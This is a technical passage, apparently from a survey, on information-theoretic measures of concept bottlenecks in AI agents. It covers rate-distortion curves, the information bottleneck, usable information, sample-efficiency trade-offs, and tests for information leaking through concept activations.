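The limit of 0.811 for one bit in the four-box problem is one point on a curve that gives the best value any policy can reach at each number of bits. If a developer can write the problem as a table of states, actions and rewards, a computer can trace the curve exactly. The developer can then see how much value a few more bits would add, and how far a particular set of concepts falls below the best value possible with the same number of bits.

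### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

It is easier to trace the curve by fixing a price for information than by fixing a budget. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, look for the policy π that maximises

β · V(π) − I(S; A),

where V(π) is the value of the policy, I(S; A) is the mutual information between state and action, and β is a trade-off weight. If β is 0, only information counts, and the best policy ignores the state. As β grows, reward counts for more and the policy uses more bits. Each β gives a point on the curve, and the slope there is 1/β. In other words, a little more information raises the value at a rate of 1/β for every 1.44 bits.

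Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut separately published an algorithm for problems of this form in 1972. For an agent that acts once, it works as follows:

1. Choose β, and guess how often the agent takes each action overall. Call this P(a), and give no action a probability of zero.
2. In each state, set the probability of each action in proportion to P(a) · e^(β·r(s, a)), where r(s, a) is the reward.
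3. Recompute P(a) by averaging these probabilities over the states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, then record the policy's value and its mutual information.

The information a policy uses is the average of log[π(a|s)/P(a)], which measures how far the agent's choices in each state depart from its overall action frequencies, P(a). Step 2 finds the best policy for the current P(a), and step 3 finds the P(a) that minimizes this average for that policy, so neither step can make the objective worse. Abel (2020) notes in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that the algorithm converges to the global optimum.

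In the four-box problem, suppose β is 2.55 and the first guess is that the agent names box 1 in 40% of cases and each other box in 20%. Repeating the steps lowers the 40% to 31%, then 28%, then 26%, approaching 25%. Once the agent names all four boxes equally often, it names the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + 3).

| β | Bits | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.475 |
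| 1.70 | 0.5 | 0.645 |
| 2.55 | 1 | 0.811 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 0.948 |
| No limit | 2 | 1 |

The curve rises steeply and then flattens. The first half-bit adds 0.395 to the value, the next half-bit adds 0.166, and the whole second bit adds only 0.189. An agent that gives up information therefore loses little value at first and much more as it nears zero bits.

The algorithm needs the reward of every action in every state and sums over all the states, so Lai and Gershman call it intractable for large problems. They also derive a version that learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives β times its reward, minus log[π(a|s)/P(a)], and learns from this signal by ordinary reinforcement learning. Tasks with many steps are harder still, because the policy also affects how often each state occurs.

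### Estimating the curve from human behaviour

Lai and Gershman used this curve to study people. In their theory of *policy compression*, people have a limited capacity for basing actions on the situation, so they fall back on actions they take often. The researchers had 200 people learn which of three keys to press for each of three images. They used each person's choices to estimate how many bits the images conveyed about the keys pressed, and plotted this against the person's average reward.

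In one condition of the first task, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others. If the best key always paid, a person who ignored the images could be right 60% of the time, instead of a third of the time when all three are equally common. The curve therefore starts higher. People earned more in this condition while using about the same number of bits. When they got one of the rarer images wrong, they had a slight tendency to press the common image's key, although the other wrong key paid just as often.

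In the second task, one key worked for all three images, and two of the images also had a second key that worked equally well. People preferred the shared key, and they earned more with fewer bits than when every image had its own key. The third task cut the time limit from two seconds to one, which lowered both the bits and the reward.

Most people fell below the optimal curve, so limited capacity can't be their only source of error. The number of bits each person used was moderately correlated across tasks, but this could reflect either a fixed capacity or how much effort each person chose to make. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* applies the same method to mice that had to report which side of a screen showed a pattern.

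The same recipe would work for a trained agent, using a log of its states and actions. But small samples make mutual information look too high, by roughly (number of states − 1) × (number of actions − 1)/(1.39 × number of observations) bits. With three images, three keys and 90 trials, the bias is only 0.03 bits. For an agent with ten yes-or-no concepts and ten actions, the estimated information between concepts and actions would still be about 0.7 bits too high after 10,000 steps.

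### The information bottleneck

Sometimes nobody can write down a sensible loss. Abel gives the example of compressing an image: inverting every pixel produces a huge error by most measures, yet a viewer can still make out the scene. The *information bottleneck*, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, avoids the problem by naming a *target* Y that the compressed code should help to predict. It looks for a code T of the input X that minimises

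I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y).

The first term measures how many bits the code keeps about the input, and the second measures how many bits it provides about the target, Y. The standard algorithm resembles Blahut-Arimoto, with an extra step that updates the prediction of Y for each code value. Unlike Blahut-Arimoto, it may stop at a local optimum, and Abel knows of no efficient method that finds the global one.

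Scoring a code by its information about a target differs from rate-distortion with reward, because every bit about the target counts equally, however much reward depends on it. Suppose an expert driver uses each of two equally good lanes half the time, in a pattern that looks random but is predictable, and independently brakes for a pedestrian in 1% of situations. The lane choice carries 1 bit and the braking only 0.08. If the target is the expert's action and the code can keep one bit, a code that drops the braking entirely scores as well as one that keeps it and loses a little information about the lane. Under a loss based on reward, the second code would be far better.

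### Compressing an expert's policy

Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, apply the information bottleneck to an agent that learns from an expert. The code sorts states into cells, and the target is the expert's action. Because the expert is fixed, how often each state occurs is also fixed, which removes one difficulty of multi-step tasks.

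As Abel describes it, the method minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the cells, which is the average number of bits needed to say which cell a state is in. The second is β times the average divergence between the expert's action probabilities in a state and those of its cell. Each round moves every state to a cell that is common and in which the expert acts much as it does in that state. It then recomputes how common each cell is and averages the expert's action probabilities within it.

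The main test was Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid in which an agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. With β = 0, the method put every state in one cell, and the resulting policy's value was about 0.45 lower than the expert's. With two cells, the policy nearly matched the expert, provided it could choose at random within a cell. At β = 1, the method produced four cells, which corresponded roughly to "move up", "move right" and so on. Raising β to 20 produced many more cells but no better policy.

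Abel also tried a neural-network version on the video game Breakout, with a code of 25 numbers. As β increased, the agent scored higher, though still below the expert, and a separate network could reconstruct more of the screen from the code, including the paddle's position and the shape of the bricks. Abel cautions that such reconstructions may show only what is easy to recover from the code, rather than everything it contains.

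The method's guarantee is missing a factor that grows with the length of the task, like the one in earlier bounds based on abstraction error. Abel's theorem limits the lost value to the square root of twice the average divergence, times the highest possible value, but small differences can add up over many steps. Suppose the expert earns 1 at every step, while the compressed policy has a 1% chance per step of slipping into a state with no rewards and no way out. With γ = 0.99, the compressed policy loses about half of the expert's value, although the formula allows a loss of less than a fifth.

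*Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) raises a different objection, that cells built this way can represent only the policies they were trained on, so an agent can't use them to plan for a new task. Its method keeps information about action values instead of about the expert's actions.

### Compressing the environment and the actions

An agent that doesn't yet know its environment can also save bits by learning a simpler version of it. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compress the agent's beliefs about the environment's rewards and transitions. Two models of an environment are *value equivalent* if they give the same one-step predictions of value for every policy and value function the designer cares about. Their distortion measure is the largest squared difference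 between the two models' predictions.

In each episode, the agent draws an environment from its current beliefs, replaces it with a compressed version, follows the best policy for that version, and updates its beliefs from what happens. Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the benefit with an environment of N separate problems, where the nth problem gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. The standard algorithm tries to learn all of them. With 1,000 problems, the first 100 account for about 69% of the highest possible reward, so an agent could learn only those and still do reasonably well.

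*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) proves an upper bound on the total reward the agent loses while learning. The bound has two forms, one for the simplest model that achieves a chosen loss (reading the curve from the value axis) and one for the best model within a given capacity (reading it from the bits axis). The work is theoretical, and the paper leaves how to run the algorithm on concrete problems to future research.

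*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) compresses states and actions together. This helps when the same move has different names in different situations. In walking, for example, "advance the free leg" means the right leg at one moment and the left leg at the next. The objective is the sum of the bits kept about the state, the bits kept about the action, and β times a distortion. The distortion between two state-action pairs is the difference in their immediate rewards plus γ times the distance between their distributions over next states.

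Rosas also proves that the error in the estimated values is at most

(learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ),

where the learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the compressed problem, and the abstraction error measures what the compression distorts. This suggests starting with a small β and raising it whenever the learning error falls to the size of the abstraction error, since further practice on the coarse problem would then achieve little.

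Rosas tested the rule on three small problems: a version of Four Rooms, a taxi that carries passengers, and a grid where the agent needs a key to open a door. The table shows the share of state-action information at the first point where the policy was optimal. This share is 2 to the power of the bits kept, divided by the number of state-action pairs.

| Problem | State-action pairs | Share kept | Share kept by exact merging | Bits kept |
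|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 32% | 95% | 9.0 of 10.7 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 16% | 33% | 8.9 of 11.6 |
| Door and key | 1,165 | 13% | 20% | 7.3 of 10.2 |

Exact merging combines only pairs that are equivalent for planning. Most of the reduction came from states in Four Rooms, from actions in the taxi problem, and from both in the key problem.

The savings look smaller in bits, and 9 bits is far more than Abel's method needed in its own Four Rooms grid, where four cells carry at most 2 bits. The grids differ in size, but most of the gap probably comes from what each method preserves. Abel's cells must reproduce one expert's actions, whereas Rosas's codes must preserve rewards and transitions even for actions that a good agent would never take. Neither result is the smallest number of bits the task requires in general, so a bit count means little without the loss that produced it.

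### Information objectives that discard what the agent needs

Choosing the wrong objective can do more harm than wasting bits. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, examined three objectives used to learn a compact code for an agent's observations. They assumed unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so any failure comes from the objective itself.

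| What the code must preserve | Always enough for the best policy? |
|---|---|
| What the current code and action reveal about the next code | Yes |
| What the current code alone reveals about a later code | No |
| What the codes before and after a step reveal about the action | No |

The second objective fails when two states lead to the same places by opposite actions. If the training data come from an agent that acts at random, both states predict the same future, so the code can merge them without making its predictions worse. In the researchers' example, an agent using this code earned 0.5 instead of 1, because the code didn't indicate which action led to the reward.

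The third objective can drop anything the agent doesn't control. A self-driving car doesn't affect the colour of a traffic light, so the code may omit the colour and the car may drive through a red light. In a small example, this objective also halved the agent's reward. Adding a requirement to predict the current reward doesn't fix the problem, because two states can give the same reward now and still require different actions.

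Rakelly and colleagues then trained codes on 50,000 random moves from a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. With the third objective, the code recorded the fruit's position poorly, and agents that used it learned more slowly and reached lower final scores. When the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit, the code from the second objective predicted the gripper's state no better than chance. Adding random coloured circles to the background widened the gaps.

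The first objective worked in every test. But it requires keeping all predictable information, whether or not that information affects reward, so it is a poor guide for a bottleneck with few bits. A developer who picks concepts because they predict the future or explain past actions should still check them against the action values.

### The variational deficiency bottleneck

Banerjee and Montúfar (2018), in *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck*, try to get closer to decisions by replacing the information about the target with a form of deficiency. Their method minimises

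deficiency + β · I(Z; X),

where Z is the code and X the input. (β now multiplies the information, so a larger β means more compression.) The deficiency is the smallest average divergence between the true probabilities of each answer and the predictions that some random encoding can produce through the decoder.

They prove that this deficiency equals the extra loss in one decision problem, where the agent assigns a probability to every possible answer and loses −log of the probability it gave to the right one. The result doesn't extend to other rewards, so the deficiency would still count a missed pedestrian the same as any other unlikely event.

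The method changes one step of the usual *variational information bottleneck*, a version of the information bottleneck for neural networks. Both methods draw random codes for each input. The usual method computes a loss for each code and averages the losses, while the new one averages the predicted probabilities and computes the loss from that average. If two codes assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the right answer, the usual loss is 1.74 bits and the new one is 1 bit. With only one code per input, the methods are the same.

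On images of handwritten digits, averaging over 12 codes saved about 50 bits per image at one setting while keeping the same information about the digit. Identifying the digit takes only 3.3 bits, so the usual code had kept a great deal of unnecessary information. Accuracy rose from 98.69% to 98.78%. On corrupted versions of the digits, variants of the method cut the average error by 6% to 15%. On corrupted photographs, the change in error ranged from a 3% cut to a slight increase.

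These gains don't directly apply to an agent that acts on a single code. Suppose two images are equally likely, and a door is open with probability 0.9 given the first and shut with probability 0.9 given the second. An encoder that outputs "open" 90% of the time for the first image and 10% of the time for the second reproduces these probabilities on average, so the deficiency is zero. But an agent that receives one such code is right only 82% of the time, compared with 90% if it sees the image. At test time, Banerjee and Montúfar averaged predictions over 12 codes for each image, so their classifier could use more information than a single code carries.

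### The cost of few bits and the cost of legibility

Even a curve based on the right reward doesn't give the full cost of a concept bottleneck, because the best code for a given number of bits usually doesn't consist of human concepts. The curve does make it possible to split the unavoidable cost in two. Let V(I) be the height of the curve at the number of bits I that the concepts carry about the state. Then

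unavoidable cost = [V\* − V(I)] + [V(I) − V\*_g].

The first bracket is the loss from having few bits, which no code of that size can avoid. The second is the extra loss from legibility, that is, from using these concepts instead of the best code of that size.

| Signal in the four-box problem | Bits | Cost of few bits | Cost of legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Even" | 1 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| "The number is 1" | 0.81 | 0.244 | 0.256 |
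| "Even" and "greater than 2" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy reading | 1 | 0.189 | 0 |

For "even", legibility accounts for more than half of the total. The name "legibility" is slightly inaccurate, though, because better names wouldn't recover any of the 0.311. Counting descriptions already showed that no hard code of one bit or less can exceed 0.5 in this task.

In other tasks, the choice of names matters a lot. Suppose the agent only has to press left or right, and left is correct when the prize is in box 1 or box 4. One bit is enough to earn 1. But "even" and "greater than 2" each earn only 0.5 on their own, so either one has a legibility cost of 0.5, and none of the loss comes from having few bits. Someone looking at the optimal code might notice that boxes 1 and 4 are at the ends of the row. Adding the concept "the box is at an end" removes the loss.

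The optimal code could also simply name the action, such as "press left". A person can read that, but it doesn't explain why the agent should press left. The same is true of Abel's four cells in Four Rooms, which mostly restate the expert's move. A small loss from requiring legibility is therefore encouraging only if the concepts describe the agent's situation.

Rosas checked how closely compressed codes matched readable features in a simulated ring of two to seven computers, where failures spread between neighbours and the agent can restart one machine at a time. The codes shared about 1 bit with the number of failed machines and 0.8 bits with the length of the longest run of failures. The number of failed machines was the best match, at 0.47 on a normalised scale. The codes thus overlapped with facts an administrator might name, but no single feature came close to describing them fully.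 Rosas didn't test how well an agent would perform with only the named features, which would measure their legibility cost.

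## When limited data or computation makes a bottleneck free or helpful

The theorems so far assume an agent that knows every relevant probability and can compute anything. A bottleneck can never help such an agent, because the agent can work out the concepts itself from the full observation. A real agent has to learn to do that with limited examples and computation. If it hasn't learned to, the concepts may be more useful to it than the observation they came from.

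### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher with a public encryption key. With unlimited computation anyone could recover the text, so the encrypted message carries as much mutual information about any question as the plain text does. But a reader with an ordinary computer and no decryption key learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message helps this reader a great deal, even though no processing can increase mutual information.

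Their alternative, *predictive V-information* or usable information, depends on who is reading. V is a family of predictors, each of which turns an observation x into a probability for every possible answer y. The family must also allow a predictor to ignore the observation. Then

H_V(Y|X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any predictor f in V achieves,

usable information I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

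where H_V(Y) is the same minimum without an observation. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase it.

In the earlier task, the agent should press left if the prize is in box 1 or 4, and right otherwise. It sees whether the box number is even and whether it is greater than 2, and left is correct when both facts are true or both are false. Suppose V contains only predictors that add up a weight for each true fact and convert the total into a probability. The best of these always answers 50%, so the usable information is 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit. Replacing the two facts with the single concept "the box is at an end" raises the usable information to 1 bit.

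The concept also improves the agent's actions. An agent that acts on a weighted sum of the two facts can be right for at most three of the four boxes, which earns 0.75. With the concept, it earns 1. Usable information, like mutual information, doesn't determine value, since the facts carry 0 usable bits here but still let the agent earn 0.75, while a blind agent earns 0.5. The gain from the concept comes from the step that computes it, which combines the facts in a way that V doesn't allow. An unrestricted agent with the same extra step would also earn 1, so comparing the two agents is only fair if both get the same total computation.

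The same gap can arise inside a neural network. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that an internal representation can have high mutual information with a target but little usable information about it, because it encodes the target in a very convoluted form.

Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate from N examples is at most a term that depends on the complexity of V plus a term that shrinks as 1/√N. A developer could therefore estimate how much information a given type of policy can extract from a concept set. But this estimate can't replace mutual information in the earlier caps on value, because a policy outside V might extract more.

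Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They note that AlphaZero learned superhuman play from only the rules of a game and a training algorithm, although by Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing. They define *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to that learner. A rough estimate is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. But epiplexity doesn't depend on any particular task, so a developer can't use it to determine whether the structure matters for reward.

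### Fewer policies to search

Concepts can also reduce the number of examples an agent needs. An agent that chooses one of A actions for each of K descriptions has A^K possible policies. If it can tell 1,000 photographs apart and names one of four boxes, it has 4^1000 policies, but if it knows only whether the number is even, it has 4^2, or 16. With fewer policies to choose from, a bad one is less likely to look best by luck.

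François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017), in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, split an agent's total loss into the part that would remain with unlimited data and the part due to limited data. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the second part is at most

[2R/(1 − γ)²] · √(ln(2K·A^(1+K)/δ)/(2n)),

where R is the highest reward per step and n is the number of samples of each action under each description. For large K, this grows roughly as √(K/n). Like the earlier bounds, it is loose. With two descriptions, four actions, γ = 0.9, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, it permits a loss of 13, when no policy can earn more than 10.

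In their experiments, they generated 50 small random problems with hidden states and computed policies from between 2 and 5,000 recorded runs. Some policies used only the current observation, and others also used one or two earlier steps. Policies that used only the current observation did best with few runs, and the best memory length increased with the amount of data. Neural networks overfitted less than tables did, so counting policies probably overstates the advantage of a small concept set for modern agents.

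Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, analyse agents that explore as they learn. They measure *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the environment from the start. For a standard exploration algorithm that sees only X descriptions instead of all S states, regret after K episodes of H steps is at most of the order of

c·K + H·√(X·A·H·K),

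leaving out logarithmic factors. Here c limits the value lost per episode by treating merged states as one. Reducing a million states to 100 descriptions divides the second term by 100. But the first term grows in proportion to the number of episodes and the second only with its square root, so in a long enough run the error from merging dominates. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that in the worst case no agent restricted to the descriptions can avoid a loss that grows this way.

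The saving also depends on somebody supplying good descriptions. If the agent has to choose among all possible ways of grouping the states, its worst-case regret depends on S again.

### How the sign of the measured cost can flip

The measured capability loss equals the unavoidable loss plus the bottlenecked agent's learning error minus the unrestricted agent's. These errors shrink at different rates as data accumulates, so the measured capability loss can change sign.

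Suppose the agent looking for the prize sees one of 1,000 equally likely photographs, 250 for each box. Each training example is a random photograph with the right answer. The unrestricted agent memorises the examples and guesses on new photographs. The bottlenecked agent receives only "even" or "odd" from a perfect concept predictor and names a box that was right in an earlier example with the same description.

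| Training examples | Unrestricted agent | Agent with "even" | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The bottleneck causes an unavoidable capability loss of 0.5, however many examples the agents learn from. After 100 examples, the bottlenecked agent has almost no learning error and the unrestricted agent has a learning error of 0.68. The measured loss is therefore 0.5 + 0 − 0.68 = −0.18, which means the bottlenecked agent performs better. The measured loss becomes positive at about 405 examples.

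The bottlenecked agent leads at first because it has been given useful knowledge, and the restriction doesn't help. An agent that receives both the photograph and the concept can use its memory for familiar photographs and the concept for new ones. It earns about 0.55 after 100 examples and 0.82 after 1,000, and never falls behind either of the other agents. The bottlenecked agent would never lead if its concept predictor, which is perfect here, had to learn by memorising the same examples. A developer who reports that a bottleneck saves data should therefore count the data used to learn the concepts.

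### Concept sets as inductive bias

*Inductive bias* is whatever leads a learner to prefer some rules over others before it has seen enough data to decide. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, build it into their definition of a concept. A new concept has to meet two conditions:

- *Expressiveness:* with enough data, adding the concept to the existing set reduces the error.
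- *Model-aware inductive bias:* with little data, a model that uses the enlarged set has a lower error than a model without a bottleneck.

Adding concepts makes a bottleneck more expressive but weakens its inductive bias. The paper's main theorem gives a formula for this trade-off in linear models, including a penalty for what the concepts leave out, which matters more as the number of examples grows. The qualitative trade-off is plausible, but the exact formula isn't reliable because its proof uses a matrix identity that doesn't hold in general. For example, if there are 100 input features and five concepts fully determine the answer, five noise-free examples are enough to find the rule exactly, but the formula gives a remaining error of about 91% of the initial error.

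Their experiments used CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. GPT-4 generated concepts such as "floppy ears", and each concept's value was the similarity between its text and the image. A linear classifier then used either these values or CLIP's full representation of the image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, smaller concept sets did better than larger ones when there were few training images, but worse when there were many. On datasets of birds, food and textures, the classifier using concept values did better than the one using the full representation when there were fewer than ten images per class, but fell behind as the data grew. These trained systems show the same reversal as the four-box table. The concept values were real numbers, so these were soft bottlenecks, and the results may not carry over to hard ones.

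Concepts also helped when the test images differed from the training images. In 12 tests, classifiers had to recognise animals or vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings, for example dogs on shelves after training on dogs in boats. The concept model was more accurate in all 12, usually by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, both models trained on 750 CIFAR-10 images and then classified ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The concept model was right 78.8% of the time, and the other model 70.4%. Concepts such as "floppy ears" leave out the background, so the classifier can't rely on it. Unlike an advantage that comes only from having little data, this one might remain after training on more images with the same misleading backgrounds.

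Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar argument for agents. They use the game of hot and cold on an infinite grid, where the agent learns only whether each move took it closer to the goal. The agent trains from starting points within three steps of the goal and is tested from further away. An agent that tracks its exact position would meet positions it had never seen, but eight abstract states, one for each direction of movement, are enough to play nearly perfectly at any distance. Their bound on the loss is U-shaped in the number of abstract states, because too few merge situations that need different actions and too many leave some that the agent never met in training. The shape depends on an assumption about which abstract states the agent visits, so the bound doesn't give the best number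 for a real task.

All of these results are conditional. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) states that, to help, one kind of constraint on concept models has to reduce the error from limited data by more than it adds in other error. Even then, the paper proves only that the constraint lowers an upper bound on the error, and it says this doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

### Very small bottlenecks that nobody can read

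*Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (Todorov and Sabatelli, 2026) tested how narrow a bottleneck can be if it doesn't have to be interpretable. An encoder network turned each observation into a list of numbers (128 to 512 in most tasks). A fixed random projection then reduced these to k numbers, which were the only input to the rest of the agent. The projection was *orthogonal*, meaning its k directions were at right angles and of equal length. The encoder was trained through the projection, so it could learn to put the information the agent needed into those k directions.

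| Tasks | Numbers in the bottleneck | Result compared with no bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Simple control, such as balancing a pole | 2 | Equal (1 was too few) |
| MinAtar, simplified video games | 1 to 3 | Equal |
| Five Atari games and four simulated robots | A small number that varied by task | Equal |
| Meta-World, ten robot-arm tasks at once | 24 | Slightly better |

The researchers ran each configuration ten times and used training settings tuned for the unrestricted agent, so the comparison didn't favour the bottleneck. On a simulated humanoid with k = 8, changing the encoder's width made little difference. When they replaced the orthogonal design with an ordinary random projection on the humanoid, the encoder's outputs grew out of control and performance fell.

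These dimensions are not human concepts. Todorov and Sabatelli plotted them for two of the simpler tasks and found smooth curves along which the agent's value estimate rose, but the axes didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the environment. A small k also doesn't mean that the bottleneck carries few bits, because each of the k values is a real number.

Their theorem helps explain why so few numbers are enough. It shows that a bottleneck loses nothing if k is at least the *rank* of the values the agent has to compute, which is the number of independent directions in the encoder's output that those values depend on. Balancing a pole involves two actions, so a sufficiently powerful encoder could compute both action values itself and pass on only those, leaving the agent's reasons out of the bottleneck. The experiments are good evidence that narrowing the bottleneck often doesn't reduce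 capability by itself, but they don't measure how much capability an agent loses when its bottleneck must also be legible.

### Is the interpretability tax illusory?

One reading of this evidence is that a bottleneck often does not hurt performance, or even improves it. Many tasks need only a small part of what the agent observes, and real agents train on limited data, so good concepts can remove at least as much learning error as they add by leaving out information. The x-ray models that did better with a bottleneck fit this reading, as do the game-playing agents that matched their baselines.

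On the other reading, the bottleneck still reduces capability, but the loss is hidden until data and compute are plentiful. More training shrinks the unrestricted system's learning error but doesn't change the unavoidable loss from the bottleneck. The reversals on birds, food and textures support this reading. It matters more for developers of the largest models, so later experiments on language models track how the gap between bottlenecked and unrestricted systems changes with scale.

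Which reading is right for a given system depends mostly on whether the bottleneck unavoidably reduces capability. In the photograph example, an agent with both "even" and "greater than 2" earns almost 1 after 100 examples, and the unrestricted agent eventually matches it but never overtakes it. With "even" alone, the unrestricted agent overtakes after about 405 examples. Both bottlenecks look beneficial at 100 examples, so a single comparison can't distinguish the two cases. A developer can learn more by training both systems on several amounts of data and checking whether the unrestricted agent only catches up or goes on to overtake. Even then, it may overtake only with more data than the developer tested.

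## Checking that the bottleneck really restricts information

When an agent with a concept bottleneck performs as well as one without, the concepts may be good enough for the task, or the bottleneck may not be restricting information. Suppose the agent looking for the prize has one soft concept, "the number is even", and the concept predictor outputs 0.1 for box 1, 0.4 for box 3, 0.6 for box 2 and 0.9 for box 4. Rounding these scores classifies every box correctly as odd or even, so the predictor looks perfect. But each box has its own score, so a policy can learn which score belongs to which box and earn 1. The measured loss of reward is then zero, although the unavoidable loss with this concept is 0.5.

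Standard training doesn't prevent such leakage. Almudévar and colleagues point out that it requires each activation to predict its concept but not to exclude other information. In the worst case, one activation could encode the entire input. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), an early critique of the design, examined which parts of an input affected each concept's value and found that they didn't correspond to anything meaningful. Accurate concept predictions are therefore weak evidence that the bottleneck works.

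### Rounding the concept values

The easiest check is to round every concept value to yes or no, retrain the policy and compare the scores. In the example, the score falls from 1 to 0.5, the most a policy can achieve from the concept "even" alone. But rounding also removes genuine uncertainty about the concepts, so the fall can overstate the leakage.

The training method helps separate the two. In joint training, the two parts of the model learn together and can develop a private code like the four scores above. In independent training, the second part learns from true yes-or-no labels, so it cannot learn such a code. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports accuracy for all four combinations on CUB, the standard set of bird photographs, and AwA2, a set of animal photographs.

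| Dataset and training | Hard | Soft | Gain from soft values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, joint | 65.0% | 70.8% | 5.8 points |
| Birds, independent | 64.4% | 63.9% | −0.5 points |
| Animals, joint | 85.3% | 87.6% | 2.3 points |
| Animals, independent | 83.6% | 85.2% | 1.6 points |

On the bird dataset, soft concept values help only when the concept predictor and the label predictor are trained together, which suggests that the values leak information beyond the concepts themselves. On the animal dataset, most of the gain remains when the two are trained independently, and it probably comes from the values reflecting real uncertainty about which concepts are present.

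A hard bottleneck can also leak if the predictor uses one concept's value to signal something else. Suppose the agent has a second concept, "the photograph is in colour", which is true half the time and unrelated to the prize. A jointly trained predictor could output "in colour" whenever the box number is greater than 2. The agent would earn 1 from two yes-or-no values, but the colour value would be right only half the time. Checking the accuracy of each concept would reveal this.

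### Measuring what each activation carries

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage in bits. Write C_i for the true value of a concept, Ĉ_i for its activation and Y for the right answer to the task. Their two scores, *concepts-task leakage* and *interconcept leakage*, are based on the differences

I(Ĉ_i; Y) − I(C_i; Y) and I(Ĉ_i; C_j) − I(C_i; C_j).

Concepts-task leakage is how much more information the activation carries about the answer than the concept itself does. Interconcept leakage is the same difference, measured for another concept, C_j, instead of the answer. In the four-box example, the score carries 2 bits about the box and the true value of "even" carries 1, so the concepts-task leakage is 1 bit. The interconcept leakage is also 1 bit, because the score shows whether the number is greater than 2 and "even" carries no information about that.

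Parisini and colleagues found that these scores predict how a model responds when people correct its concepts.

Measuring each activation separately can miss information spread across several. Almudévar and colleagues use a ratio that covers the whole layer. They withhold a fact N from the concept list and compute

[H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N),

where H is uncertainty in bits, C the true concepts and Z all the activations together. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about N that the activations remove beyond what the concepts already reveal. In the example, with "greater than 2" as the withheld fact, it is 100%.

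One test used MPI3D, a set of computer-controlled images in which the task is to name an object's shape. The concept list left out the object's horizontal position, which the task required, and its vertical position, which the task didn't require. The activations of an ordinary concept bottleneck model removed 28% of the uncertainty about the horizontal position and 7% of the uncertainty about the vertical one, so leakage includes facts that don't help with the task. In *concept embedding models*, which represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, the figures were 43% and 16%, higher than in a network with no concepts.

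These ratios are estimates from classifiers trained to recover the withheld facts. A classifier can fail to extract information that a policy could use, so a low ratio doesn't prove that the bottleneck keeps that information from the policy.

### Overwriting a concept

If an activation carries only information about its concept, then replacing a correct value with the standard value for "yes" or "no" shouldn't change what the agent does. Koh and colleagues took these standard values from the top and bottom of each activation's usual range, which in the four-box example would be 0.9 and 0.1. Overwriting a score of 0.6 with 0.9 leaves the concept unchanged, since both mean "even", but the agent switches from box 2 to box 4. If somebody overwrites every score this way, the agent always names box 1 or box 4, and its expected reward drops from 1 to 0.5 even though every concept was already correct.

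Trained models show milder versions of this. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error of an ordinary concept bottleneck model. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, the accuracy of jointly trained soft models dipped partway through a series of corrections.

Passing this test doesn't rule out leakage, because an agent may respond correctly to its concepts and still rely on something else. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) makes this point about models with a side channel.

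### Looking for side channels

Designers sometimes add side channels to recover accuracy when the concepts leave something out. Steerling-8B, a language model covered in a later section, has unlabelled channels of this kind. In an agent, a side channel can also arise by accident, for example through a memory that stores rewards. A developer can find most side channels by tracing every path from the observation to the action.

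To find out whether a side channel matters, Debot and Marra run the model in two modes. The default mode uses the side channel normally. The *bottleneck mode* replaces its content with something that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. Their *Sidechannel Independence Score* (SIS) is

SIS = the share of inputs for which both modes give the same prediction.

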